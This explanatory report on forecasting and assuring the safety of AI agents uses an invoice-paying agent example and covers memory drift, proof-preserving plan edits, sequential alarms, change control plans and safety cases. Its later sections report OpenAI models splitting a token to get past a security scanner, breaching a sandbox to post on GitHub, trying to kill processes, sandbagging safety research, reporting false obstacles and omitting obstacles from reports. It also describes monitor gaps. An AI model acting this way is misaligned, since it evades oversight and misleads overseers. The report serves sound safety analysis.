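Permissions secure the first condition. If the invoice agent also has the password for the bank's website, it can pay a supplier without calling the payment tool, so the rule won't be triggered. The company should give the agent no credentials for any other way of making payments. Permissions are simple to enforce because they don't depend on what happened earlier, but for the same reason, removing the permission to pay more than £10,000 would also stop approved payments above that amount. A sensible arrangement uses permissions to ensure the agent can pay only through the payment tool, and a rule to decide which payments the tool will make.

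The company still has to forecast how often the agent will attempt forbidden payments. If the agent attempts them on 1% of 2,000 invoices a month, managers will have 20 blocked payments to review. At 15% they will have 300, and may start approving them without reading them. The checker must also distinguish an attempted payment from a completed one. Ferrando points out that a monitor which treats a blocked attempt as a permanent violation may reject every later request, including valid ones.

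Where a check is uncertain, the company has to choose how strict to make it. *Look Before You Leap* (2026) recommends setting a minimum level of safety and then letting through as many correct actions as possible, since a checker that refuses everything is safe but useless. It favours some overcaution because people can recover from a wrongly refused action but may not notice a wrongly permitted one. That suits payments, where a manager can correct a mistaken refusal in a few minutes. The same caution could halt the agent's work if it were applied to every email.

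Much of the remaining risk also comes from emails. The invoice agent could promise a supplier early payment, accept worse terms or mislead a manager into recording an approval, all through tools it has permission to use. The company can require a person to read certain messages before they are sent, but to choose which ones, it needs to predict what the agent is likely to write.

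## How long do the results hold for an agent that changes?

The company can test what its agent tends to write and use the results to decide which emails a person should read first. But the agent that writes to suppliers in December may differ from the one the company tested in June. It may have six months of notes in its memory, a new tool for converting currencies and a newer model. Adaptation is any change in an agent's behaviour after testing. The agent's surroundings also change, for example when suppliers learn which emails get them paid.

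Changes in the surroundings alter *D(s)*, the share of real cases of type *s*. If the company recorded its test results by type of invoice and no new type has appeared, it can recalculate the failure rate with the new shares. Changes to the agent alter *p(s)*, its chance of failing in a case of type *s*, and recalculating with new shares doesn't correct for that.

The table below shows which evidence still holds after each change. It assumes that the proof covers any step the model's tools permit, and that a fixed checker guards the payment tool.

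| What changes | Earlier test results | Proof and enforced rule |
|---|---|---|
| Longer context | Apply to runs of similar length | Still hold |
| Stored memory | Apply where the model reads the same text as before | Still hold |
| New tool or permission | Weak evidence, because the model now has other options | Need rechecking |
| New harness | Weak evidence until the company compares the two | Hold if every payment still passes the checker |
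| New training | Suggest only where to look for problems | Still hold |
| Users and surroundings | Apply to types of case already tested | Hold if the proof allowed for anything outsiders might do |

### Long runs and inherited habits

An agent can change during a single run, because the model rereads the run's history before each action. *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (Arike, Donoway and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this history can pull an agent away from its goal. The agents managed investments for a fictional firm, with instructions either to maximise profit or to minimise carbon emissions. They then received news stories and emails from stakeholders that pushed for the other goal without ordering them to switch.

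The drift score compares each run with an undisturbed run by the same agent. If the agent puts 80% of its budget into the right stocks when left alone and 60% under pressure, the score is 0.2. When the instructions merely stated that the goal was profit, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93 after 30 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o drifted more than the smaller models from the same developers. Some of this drift may have been reasonable, since a fund manager might well respond to investors' complaints about emissions. Drift almost disappeared when the instructions said that profit was the "one and only goal".

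In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profit until the fund reached a certain size, then switch to cutting emissions. Agents that had spent longer pursuing profit were worse at switching. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong stocks, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens, but in the hardest condition it was slow to sell some of the stocks it already held.

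To find the cause, Arike and colleagues replaced the first phase with one meaningless message of the same length, and most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced only the agent's earlier replies with gibberish, drift increased with the number of those replies. This suggests that agents copy the pattern of their earlier behaviour, though most of the supporting correlations were not statistically significant.

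Newer models resist the original pressure but can still pick up drift from another agent. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the test with models from 2025 and found almost no drift over 30 steps. They then had each model take over a run in which GPT-4o mini had already drifted. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash continued to drift, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently returned to the assigned goal. All the takeovers started from the same GPT-4o mini run, so other runs might have different effects.

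In another experiment, Menon and colleagues edited an agent's original instructions after 15 steps, replacing the profit goal with the emissions goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit. With extended reasoning turned on, Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually switched to the emissions goal.

The invoice company could run into both problems. If it lowers its approval limit to £5,000 while the agent is halfway through a long session, the agent may keep applying the old limit. If it replaces the model but keeps the session, the new model may copy the old one's mistakes. Starting a fresh session for each invoice avoids both problems and matches the conditions of the tests, as long as the agent carries no memory from one session to the next.

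### Memory that builds up

Most companies will want their agents to remember things, such as which supplier changed its address. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied whether ordinary memories make an agent less safe when nobody is attacking it. In one example, an office assistant had read that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. In its memory, these figures became a range for European staff. When a third employee asked what to expect, the assistant promised £20,000.

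Counting an agent's mistakes over time doesn't isolate the effect of memory. Al-Tawaha and colleagues gave an email agent 1,867 messages from an Enron mailbox, covering the period before the energy company collapsed. The agent's violations accumulated, but so did those of an agent with no memory, because the emails were becoming more sensitive.

The researchers therefore saved copies of the agent's memory after different numbers of emails and tested every copy on the same set of requests. They didn't let the agent store anything from these tests. They counted a violation as memory-induced if the agent broke the rule with its memory but not without it, and took the unsafe content from something it had retrieved. An automated judge decided what counted as unsafe, and agreed with people on about 91% of 855 cases.

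Agents with memory did worse than agents without, and violations caused by memory rose as the memory grew. Changing the order of the emails made little difference, so the content of the memory mattered more than the order in which it was stored. The size of the effect in real use is unknown because the main test used requests that had already caused trouble in a pilot. With randomly chosen requests, violations also rose as the memory grew, but they were less frequent. The method measures only the harm from memory, so a company should also count the mistakes that memory prevented.

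Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, found that agents can learn the wrong lesson from success. They wrote 40 cases in which an agent's stored experiences linked an action to good feedback, for example by showing that customers who got refunds gave high ratings. Given these memories, the best models of the time, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, chose actions that put the rating ahead of the customer's or the business's interests in more than 60% of cases. Without the memories, no model did so. The researchers wrote the memories to be misleading, so the 60% doesn't show how often agents would form such memories themselves.

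In a simulation of 100 customer conversations, Shao and colleagues found that an agent did form a bad memory. It behaved well until somewhere between the fiftieth and sixtieth conversation, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. After that, its safety collapsed. They tested the agent on only ten requests every ten conversations, but such an abrupt change matters when scheduling tests. If a company tests its agent on the first of each month, a bad memory formed on the second can affect four weeks of payments.

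### A note that voids 3,000 clean runs

Suppose the invoice agent passes its 3,000 tests in June, and the payment tool has no checker. In July, a manager emails the agent that an invoice from a supplier called Marlow is fine, and records the approval properly. The agent pays the invoice and saves the note "Marlow invoices are fine to pay." The note extends the approval of one invoice to all Marlow invoices, which is the same mistake as in the first version of the temporal-logic rule.

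In August, the agent reads the note whenever Marlow sends an invoice, and half the time it pays without approval. If Marlow sends 2% of the large invoices that lack approval, the agent's failure rate on such invoices is now 1%. The June tests were sound, and the rule of three gave a rate below 0.1%, but the agent tested then didn't have the note.

The number of tests the company has to repeat depends on how notes reach the model. If the harness puts every note into every prompt, the model's input changes on all 3,000 invoices, and the company can't rely on any of the old results. If the harness retrieves only relevant notes, the company can rerun only the retrieval step to see which tests would now include the new note. If 60 would, the results of the other 2,940 still count, because the model's input would be exactly the same as before at every step.

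The company then reruns the 60. An agent that paid half of these invoices without approval would almost certainly be caught. If all 60 runs are clean, the failure rate is below 5% for Marlow and still about 0.1% for everyone else, so the overall bound is

$$0.98 \times 0.1\% + 0.02 \times 5\% \approx 0.2\%.$$

Each of the two bounds has up to a 5% chance of being wrong because the agent passed its tests by luck, so confidence that both bounds hold is only 90%. The company can tighten the result by testing more Marlow invoices, which takes much less work than repeating every test.

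This shortcut depends on logs that show what the agent retrieved. Al-Tawaha and colleagues used similar information to predict memory-induced violations before the agent replied, and caught 97% of them in one test and 98% in another. The number of false alarms also matters, because a monitor that flags every retrieval would catch every violation. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) recommends a similar approach to testing, in which the tester keeps the history and the task fixed, changes one thing, and traces the effect.

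### Agents that improve themselves

Some agents also write their own tools, rearrange their workflows or train on their own experience. Shao and colleagues measured safety before and after several such changes.

A coding agent built on a Qwen3 model summarised its strategies over three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. Before these rounds, it refused 99.4% of requests for harmful code. With the strategies in its context, it refused 54.4%, and the share of requests that produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. The agent neither refused nor succeeded in the remaining quarter of cases, so the drop in refusals alone would overstate the increase in working harmful code. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals to 66.9%.

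A workflow change that looks harmless can have a similar effect. In one case, software searched for the best way to organise an agent's work on programming problems and selected a workflow that makes three attempts and combines them. With that workflow, the agent's refusal rate for harmful requests fell from 36.3% to 5.6%. The combining step tended to choose the most detailed answer, which for a harmful request was often the most harmful one.

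When agents downloaded software to turn into tools, the best of six models rejected only 7.3% of packages with hidden malicious code. It rejected 69% when told to check for safety first, so the agents evidently had some ability to spot the danger but seldom used it unprompted. Across eight models, agents that wrote and reused their own tools acted unsafely in an average of 65.5% of 25 test cases. In nearly half of those failures, the tool itself was sound but the agent used it carelessly in a new setting, so approving each tool once, when the agent creates it, isn't enough.

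Training changes the model itself. Shao and colleagues tested models that had set themselves coding problems and learned from solving them. All became less safe, even though the problems contained nothing explicitly harmful. The decline was gradual over 200 training steps, unlike the sudden collapse caused by the refund. If this difference holds generally, periodic tests should work better for changes from training than for changes from memory, but the researchers followed only a few systems this closely. Additional safety training raised one model's safety score from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its score before it trained on its own problems.

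### Changes that preserve a proof

For some kinds of agent, certain changes require no new tests. In *Asimovian Adaptive Agents* (2000), Diana Gordon, then at the US Naval Research Laboratory, described agents whose plans are finite-state automata. Such a plan consists of states connected by arrows, like the six-state invoice table. Each arrow is labelled with the actions that lead from one state to the other, and the agent learns by editing the arrows.

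Let *L(S)* be the set of all action sequences that plan *S* allows. The plan satisfies a property *P* if every sequence in *L(S)* does. Removing an arrow, or removing an action from one, can't create a new sequence. If *S′* is the edited plan, then

$$L(S') \subseteq L(S), \quad\text{so}\quad S \models P \;\Rightarrow\; S' \models P.$$

Deleting an action from an agent's plan preserves every property already proved about the plan, so the agent never needs a new proof after a deletion. In Gordon's example, a spacecraft on another planet damages its transmitter and deletes "transmit" from its plan, and everything engineers had proved about the plan is still true.

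Gordon's agents run forever, so a run that gets stuck doesn't count as a sequence. If the invoice company deleted the only step that pays an approved invoice, the property "every approved invoice is eventually paid" could still count as true, because *L(S′)* would no longer include the stuck runs. Gordon therefore assumes that an edited plan still specifies what happens next in every situation, and adds that the learner must check that the plan isn't useless.

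Other edits are guaranteed to preserve only some properties. Suppose an agent with an approved invoice used to read its inbox and then move on to payment. After an edit, reading the inbox leaves it in the same state. The agent has gained no new actions, so any proof that it never does something forbidden still holds. But it could now read its inbox forever, so the proof that it eventually pays may fail. Gordon shows that an edit is guaranteed to preserve "never" properties exactly when it can't make any new state or action reachable.

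Additions always need a check, but some checks are very quick. Suppose the company lets the agent pay by international transfer wherever it could already pay by domestic transfer. The new action follows an existing arrow, so it leads to a state the agent could already reach. For a "never" property, the checker only has to determine whether the new action is forbidden. A new arrow is harder to check because it may let the agent reach states it couldn't reach before. The checker starts at the new arrow and searches everything that could follow. In the worst case this takes as long as a full search, but in tests on randomly generated plans, Gordon's fastest partial check was up to half a billion times faster than a full one.

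The quick checks don't cover rules that depend on earlier events, such as "an approval comes before any payment above £10,000". The company can work around this limit by treating "pay more than £10,000 in total without approval" as a separate action and forbidding it. The guarantees are also weaker when several agents each keep their own plan, because a small addition to one plan can open a new path in the combined plan. Only removals remain safe without a check.

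None of this applies directly to a neural network. Its weights affect its behaviour in every situation, so there is no single arrow to edit and no obvious place to restart a search. A language model also gives a nonzero probability to almost any text. Training changes these probabilities, but the set of things the model could do stays nearly the same, and it already included every violation before training.

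Even removing one of an agent's options can invalidate a result that it rarely does something, though a result that it never does it will still hold. Suppose that when an approval is missing, the agent asks a manager 90% of the time, holds the invoice 9% of the time and pays anyway 1% of the time. If the company removes its ability to ask, and the agent chooses between the other two in the same proportions, it will pay anyway 10% of the time.

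Gordon's result does apply to the software around the model. The agent's permissions and the payment checker together form an automaton, whatever the model is. Removing a permission preserves every proof about that automaton, but granting one means rechecking the proofs, though often only in part.

### Letting a new version in

For the model's own behaviour, the company needs a statistical rule for deciding when a new version may replace the old one. High-confidence policy improvement, a method from reinforcement learning, keeps the old version unless there is strong evidence that the new one is better. Suppose the company scores *n* independent runs of the new version, with each score between 0 and *b*, and the old version's average score is $J_{\text{old}}$. The new version replaces it only if

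$$\hat J_{\text{new}} - b\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2n}} > J_{\text{old}}.$$

The left side is a cautious estimate of the new version's true average. If the new version is no better than the old one, its chance of passing is at most δ. With 3,000 runs scored from 0 to 1 and δ at 5%, the new version has to score about 2.2 percentage points above the old one. Many small improvements will fail because the test is strict enough to rarely accept a change for the worse.

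With importance sampling, the company can also score the new version from the old agent's logs, without running it. This works for short tasks. But over 50 steps a run's weight can reach 117, as in the earlier example, and *b* rises with it. The required margin would then be 2.6, but the highest possible score is 1, so no version could pass. For long tasks, the company has to run the new version in a simulator.

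Trying many versions weakens the guarantee. If the company tests 20 versions, all of them worse than the old one, and each has a 5% chance of passing, there is a 64% chance that at least one passes. Dividing the 5% among the 20 attempts solves this but makes each test harder to pass.

The choice of score matters even more. The agent that learned to give refunds had learned to please customers, so it might have passed easily if the company had judged it on customer ratings. The invoice company should therefore require any new version to pass a separate test on unapproved payments, no matter how much faster it works.

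### An alarm that can be checked every day

An agent that passes can still get worse later, so the company will want to keep monitoring it. If the company runs a fresh test at the 5% significance level every month on an agent that hasn't changed, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 46%. Sequential tests limit the chance of ever raising a false alarm, however often the company checks.

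One such test works like a bet against the agent. The company starts with £1 of imaginary money and updates it after every large invoice that arrives without approval. If the agent pays, the stake is multiplied by 10. If it doesn't, the stake is multiplied by 0.991. These numbers come from comparing a failure rate of 1% with the permitted rate of 0.1%:

$$\frac{0.01}{0.001} = 10, \qquad \frac{0.99}{0.999} \approx 0.991.$$

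At a true rate of 0.1%, the bet is fair, because 0.001 × 10 + 0.999 × 0.991 is about 1. At any lower rate, the company loses on average. A gambler who starts a fair game with £1 and can't go into debt has at most a one in 20 chance of ever holding £20. So if the company raises the alarm when its stake reaches £20, the chance of a false alarm is at most 5%, even if it checks after every invoice for years.

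The test requires only that, given everything that has happened so far, the agent's chance of failing on the next invoice is at most 0.1%. The invoices don't have to be independent and the failure rate doesn't have to be constant, so the test suits an agent with a growing memory and a deployment in which failure rates vary from week to week.

The alarm reacts more slowly after a good record. Two failures among the first 179 invoices would set it off, but after 500 clean invoices the stake has shrunk to about one penny, and the agent would have to fail four times in quick succession. The company could restart at £1 after each known change to the agent and give each restart a share of the 5%, starting with 2.5% and halving each time. By the tenth restart, however, the alarm would need five failures in quick succession. Restarting would not work for an agent that changes after every invoice.

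A sequential test also detects a problem only after some payments have gone wrong. It can show that an agent has been failing too often, but if it raises no alarm, that doesn't show that the next memory will be harmless.

### Agreeing on changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices already have a working rule for software that changes after approval. In the United States, a predetermined change control plan lets the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorise certain future changes as part of the original application, according to Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024). Without such a plan, manufacturers have to make a new submission each time they significantly modify an approved device, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The FDA finalised its guidance on these plans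 in December 2024 and published a version dated August 2025.

According to Vecchione's *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, a plan should contain the planned changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects. The manufacturer can then make the covered changes without a new application for each. A significant change that the plan doesn't cover still needs a new review.

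The invoice company could write a similar plan for its agent:

- **Planned changes.** The agent may store suppliers' addresses, currencies and contact names. The company may install new versions of the same model.
- **Method.** Before a change takes effect, the company reruns every test in which the model would read something different. A new model version has to pass all 3,000 tests again.
- **Effects.** The company estimates how many payments a change could affect, and how large a loss would follow if the tests had missed a problem.
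- **New review.** Any new tool or permission, any stored note about approvals, or an alarm from the sequential test sends the agent back to the people who approved it.

The FDA's system assumes separate versions that can each be validated before patients encounter them, but an agent with a memory may become a new version after every task. If the company handles 2,000 invoices a month and the agent saves a note after each one, testing every version in full at $0.61 a run would cost about $3.7 million a month.

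The company can restore separate versions by holding new notes in a queue. The agent works all week with the same approved memory, and on Friday the company tests the queued notes together and releases those that pass. Lam, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents*, propose a related conceptual framework that would check each memory for consistency before storing it. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends that lasting memory be minimal, reviewable and revocable by default, but acknowledges that nobody has established how common memory failures are in deployed systems.

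The queue makes the agent slower to learn. If a manager tells it on Monday that Marlow's bank details look suspicious, it won't remember until the following week. Even warnings should wait in the queue, because a warning is more text for the model to read, and nobody can be sure that it will only rule out actions. The agent might respond by asking Marlow for new bank details and paying into whatever account it receives. The company would do better to block payments to Marlow in the payment tool, because removing a permission can't invalidate anything already proved about the tool.

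## How do forecasts enter the decision to release, and how have they fared?

The invoice company now has 3,000 clean tests, a proof about its payment tool, a checker that enforces the approval rule and a plan for handling changes. Its directors still have to decide whether this is enough to let the agent pay suppliers. Engineers in safety-critical industries present such evidence in a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) calls a system safe enough if it doesn't pose unacceptable risk, so someone first has to say how much risk is acceptable.

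### A safety case for the invoice agent

Suppose the company receives 300 invoices a month for more than £10,000, and the payment tool can't pay more than £50,000 on any of them. The directors will tolerate an expected loss of up to £20,000 a month from large payments that the company shouldn't have made. The claim is that the agent, with its present tools and permissions, will stay within that limit for its first three months.

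The agent could cause a wrong payment of this size by paying without an approval or by misleading a manager into recording one. The argument therefore needs four statements to be true:

| Statement | Evidence | Doubt that would defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| The payment tool never pays more than £10,000 on an invoice without a recorded approval | A proof, and a checker that enforces the rule | The agent can write to the approval database |
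| The agent has no other way to pay | A review of its permissions | Someone left it a password for the bank's website |
| The agent misleads a manager in fewer than 0.1% of requests for approval | 3,000 clean simulated requests | The agent recognised the tests |
| The agent in use is the agent that the company tested | The change plan and the logs | The agent has stored a note about approvals |

The proof rules out large unapproved payments for any model, and the enforced rule makes the real payment tool behave like the one in the proof. Neither helps if a manager approves an invoice because of a false statement in the agent's email, so the company needs to measure how often this happens. At a rate of 0.1%, the expected loss is 300 × 0.001 × £50,000, or £15,000 a month, which is within the limit.

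The doubt about tests is the most serious. If the true rate is 1.9%, as in the earlier example of an agent that behaved well only when it suspected a test, the expected loss is £285,000 a month and the claim fails. The directors could ask for better tests or narrow the claim, for example by limiting the agent to 20 large invoices a month, which would reduce the expected loss to £19,000 a month even at the higher rate.

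Each extra statement also adds a way for the argument to fail. If each of the four has a 5% chance of being false, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

### How developers make the decision

OpenAI's post of 18 November 2026 divides a model's progress into three stages. Researchers first train and test the model in sandboxes, then employees use it for practical work, and finally OpenAI releases it to outsiders. A safety review before each new stage considers whether the combined protections are enough for the model's abilities and access. Sandboxing matters most at first, when OpenAI is least sure of the model's alignment. Alignment and controls on the surrounding system matter more as access widens.

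Internal use is already a large step, because employees can give the model access to the wider internet, the company's code and its internal messages. OpenAI says it can stop the output of research workloads within 35 seconds of a command, but someone has to give the command. In August, OpenAI aimed to raise an alert within 30 minutes of a concern surfacing, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). For likely breaches of critical security boundaries, staff had another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm before they had to pause the activity, so an agent could keep working for about an hour after the concern surfaced.

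Forecasts enter the decision as estimates of the severity and probability of harm, which OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes making before deployment. These include harm from cyberattacks and loss of control. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes one report on whether a model has crossed a dangerous threshold of ability and another on the safeguards. The Safety Advisory Group, a group of OpenAI leaders, judges the remaining risk and makes a recommendation. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leadership can accept or reject that recommendation, with oversight from a board committee. The November post says only that the group "may" review decisions about moving between stages.

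On 29 September 2026, OpenAI also published guidelines for safety cases in reinforcement learning. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines say that teams should submit a structured case before a frontier training run, and that several senior managers should each have a veto. The managers in charge of the run should answer for the case and for any incident, including in their performance reviews. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that developers should also set thresholds that would block further progress and track whether models recognise tests, which is one of the most serious doubts about a safety case.

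These guidelines do not cover internal use or public release. OpenAI called safety cases an "aspirational north star". It acknowledged that making them as rigorous for AI as they are for aviation or nuclear power is hard, because each new level of ability adds its own complexity.

The comparable documents from Anthropic and Google DeepMind are older. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) quotes Anthropic's policy of that year, which called for an "affirmative case", close to a safety case, that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how Anthropic has reduced them to acceptable levels. Google DeepMind's policy had its governance councils review a response plan once a model reached an alert threshold. Because tests have to detect that the threshold has been reached, a model that underperformed in them might never trigger the review.

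### A model held back

OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. Reuters reported in September 2026, citing the Wall Street Journal, that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, and that OpenAI had shelved a release planned for October. If the report is right, test results changed a major commercial decision. But nobody can check the forecast behind that decision, because the public never used the model and so there is no record of how often it exceeds its scope in public use.

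Bad results don't always stop a release. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which thezvi quotes, reports that the model did about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave known obstacles out of reports on its work. OpenAI still released it. A safety case would have to explain why that weakness was acceptable for the work customers would give the model.

Test results can also delay training. In August 2026, OpenAI put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it looked for evidence of alignment in smaller ones. Predicting a large run from smaller ones is another kind of forecast, and it can miss behaviour that grows with further training, as o3's metagaming did.

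### A model that wouldn't give up

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an unreleased model that the company had designed to work alone for very long periods. The model had recently disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. When employees began using it, its persistence caused failures that the company's earlier tests had missed.

In one case, the model tried to retrieve other systems' private solutions to a problem it was working on. A security scanner blocked the attempt because it detected a login token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces, rejoined them while its program ran, and openly told the user it was doing this to get past the scanner. As with the split invoice payments, each step could look acceptable to a checker that examined it alone.

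In another case, employees told the model to post its results only to the company's internal messaging system, but the benchmark's instructions called for posting them on GitHub, a public code-sharing site. The model spent an hour finding a hole in its sandbox and then posted the results on GitHub. This happened during an internal capability test, so not all of the evidence came from ordinary work.

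OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the failures, trained the model to remember instructions over long runs, and added a monitor that reads the whole trajectory. When it replayed a small set of tasks on which the model had misbehaved, the new safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones to be of low severity. In one of these, the model tried to kill every process it had permission to kill. The command happened to time out, and the low rating fits that outcome better than it fits what the model attempted. OpenAI restored limited access and reported no serious circumvention in the following weeks.

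The replay used failures that OpenAI already knew about, so it is weak evidence about new kinds. The blogger thezvi praises the pause but objects that patching problems one by one leaves the underlying cause in place. A company can estimate how much patching will achieve by counting the kinds of failure that appear only once in a trial. Dividing that count by the total number of failures gives roughly the chance that the next failure will be of a new kind, a standard method known as Good–Turing estimation. If eight of 20 failures are one of a kind, that chance is about 40%, so fixing every known kind would remove only about 60% of future failures.

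### Weaker work on safety research

The second failure was harder to detect. OpenAI's replay of coding tasks had given a favourable forecast for GPT-6 Astra, but the company's researchers then noticed that it did poor work on safety and alignment tasks. According to OpenAI's report, quoted by thezvi, Astra added unnecessary steps, abandoned working solutions, and reported obstacles that didn't exist or that it had caused. Most of these sessions contained no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag them as misaligned.

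OpenAI then built a test from matched coding tasks that differed only in their purpose, which was either safety or making models more capable. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on the safety versions and about 16% on the others. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no gap. No single run would have revealed the problem, because a model that usually fails looks much the same whether or not it is trying. The testers had to compare the two purposes to find it, and they did so only after colleagues had complained.

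In 0.25% of safety requests and 0.11% of capability requests from employees' everyday coding work, Astra wrote in its reasoning that it would withhold help without telling the user. OpenAI thinks the true rates of underperformance may be higher, because most of the gap in its test came from runs in which Astra wrote no such statement.

The most alarming explanation is that Astra was deliberately obstructing research on controlling AI systems. A milder one is that its training to refuse harmful requests also affected how it handled research that only resembles them, such as teaching a model to evade a monitor. Marcus Williams, who led OpenAI's replay study, suggests that Astra treats such tasks as suspicious but avoids refusing openly. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs Apollo Research, gives a similar explanation.

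OpenAI's results fit the milder explanation better. The gap shrank substantially only when researchers removed every run in which Astra's reasoning expressed even brief ethical doubt, and it grew by half when the instructions told the model to be careful. Deliberate obstruction would not obviously depend on either. keltan, a user who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, says Astra put subtle mistakes into videos about the risks of AI but not into videos for an arts charity. This points towards deliberate obstruction, because making a video involves nothing dangerous, but it is one person's impression, and keltan admits to disliking OpenAI. A matched test on harmless safety work, such as tidying up a chart of test results, would help decide between the explanations.

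Neel Nanda, an AI safety researcher, points out that a model that is uncomfortable with a task should still tell the user that it doesn't want to help. A model's failure to say so matters for later releases because models now do some of the research that goes into safety cases. OpenAI's list of threats posed by GPT-6.2 Astra includes altered test results and misleading accounts of experiments. If Astra helped produce the evidence for its successor's safety, the company needs a separate reason to trust that evidence.

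### Testing the forecast on a few users first

OpenAI argues from the long-horizon case that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, so developers should release models in stages. A staged release relies on a forecast that the agent will behave with many users as it did with a few. The developer tests this forecast on a slightly larger group while it can still stop the release.

Suppose the invoice company lets its agent deal with ten long-standing suppliers for a month, and it handles all 200 of their invoices correctly. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.5% on its error rate. The next month, the agent takes on all 2,000 invoices. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula for an observer with no prior opinion, the chance that it makes no mistakes that month is 200/2,200, or about 9%. So a clean first stage isn't much reason to expect a clean second stage that is ten times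 larger. The first stage does limit the damage if the agent turns out to be bad at the job.

The ten suppliers may also differ from the rest. None of them is new, so the agent never has to set up a bank account for an unfamiliar supplier. A fraudster may also wait until the agent can pay larger sums. Some failures take time to appear. The customer-service agent that learned to grant unreasonable refunds behaved well for its first fifty conversations, so a trial of forty would have missed the problem. And if a monitor can't detect a failure, as OpenAI's couldn't detect Astra's poor work, a larger group of users will help only if some of them notice it.

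A small first stage doesn't always keep the harm small, either. OpenAI's long-horizon model posted results on GitHub, and although the company quickly closed the post, six later record-setting entries in the benchmark contest cited those results. In Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI's escaping models show why*, Steven Adler compares such incidents to a new aeroplane that crashes on a test flight and hits people who weren't on board. The invoice company's suppliers can likewise lose money during a trial they never agreed to join.

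### Outside assessors

A developer that writes its own safety case also decides how much weight to give doubts about it. In September 2026, after Anthropic promised to admit independent evaluators, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same and to give them "employee-like access". On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations.

Apollo Research will have six people working within OpenAI for four months. As thezvi reports, they will assess four claims:

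- Training did not reward models for subverting their developers' intentions.
- Demanding tests do not bring out such behaviour.
- Models have not attempted it during internal use.
- OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it.

METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests missed. Transluce has six weeks to judge the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, which studies models' internal workings, will help monitor and debug training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* notes that Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish findings.

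Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the removals affect its conclusions. It can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

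These terms are better than earlier ones in some respects. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve METR's post. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes a three-week exercise that summer by METR and Redwood Research, who could publish only a broad summary and could not independently disclose what OpenAI had removed. The exercise still found several weaknesses in OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions. OpenAI says it has fixed all those that affected its working safeguards, but the evaluators haven't checked the fixes.

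Critics say the new arrangements fall well short of Altman's pledge. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have very narrow access and that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees OpenAI had recently fired, called the pledge an "awkward overpromise" that the company wants to drop. He may have a grievance, but he was also OpenAI's technical contact for the investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

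Mother Jones, whose publisher is suing OpenAI, reports in *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) that the company acknowledges METR's assessment is narrower than the one METR had proposed. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* recommends analysing a developer's internal incidents and examining whether its training may suppress evidence of worse misalignment. OpenAI replies that no standards exist yet for this kind of assessment, that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time, and that assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the list.

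The limits on talking to staff are a serious weakness because staff were often the first to notice a problem. They noticed Astra's poor work on safety tasks before any test revealed it, and some saw warning signs weeks before the Hugging Face break-in. An assessor who sees only the records of one training run might never learn of such warnings. None of the four initial assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules, but OpenAI and Transluce plan to begin a second assessment in early 2027 that would cover how test results influence decisions to release a model.
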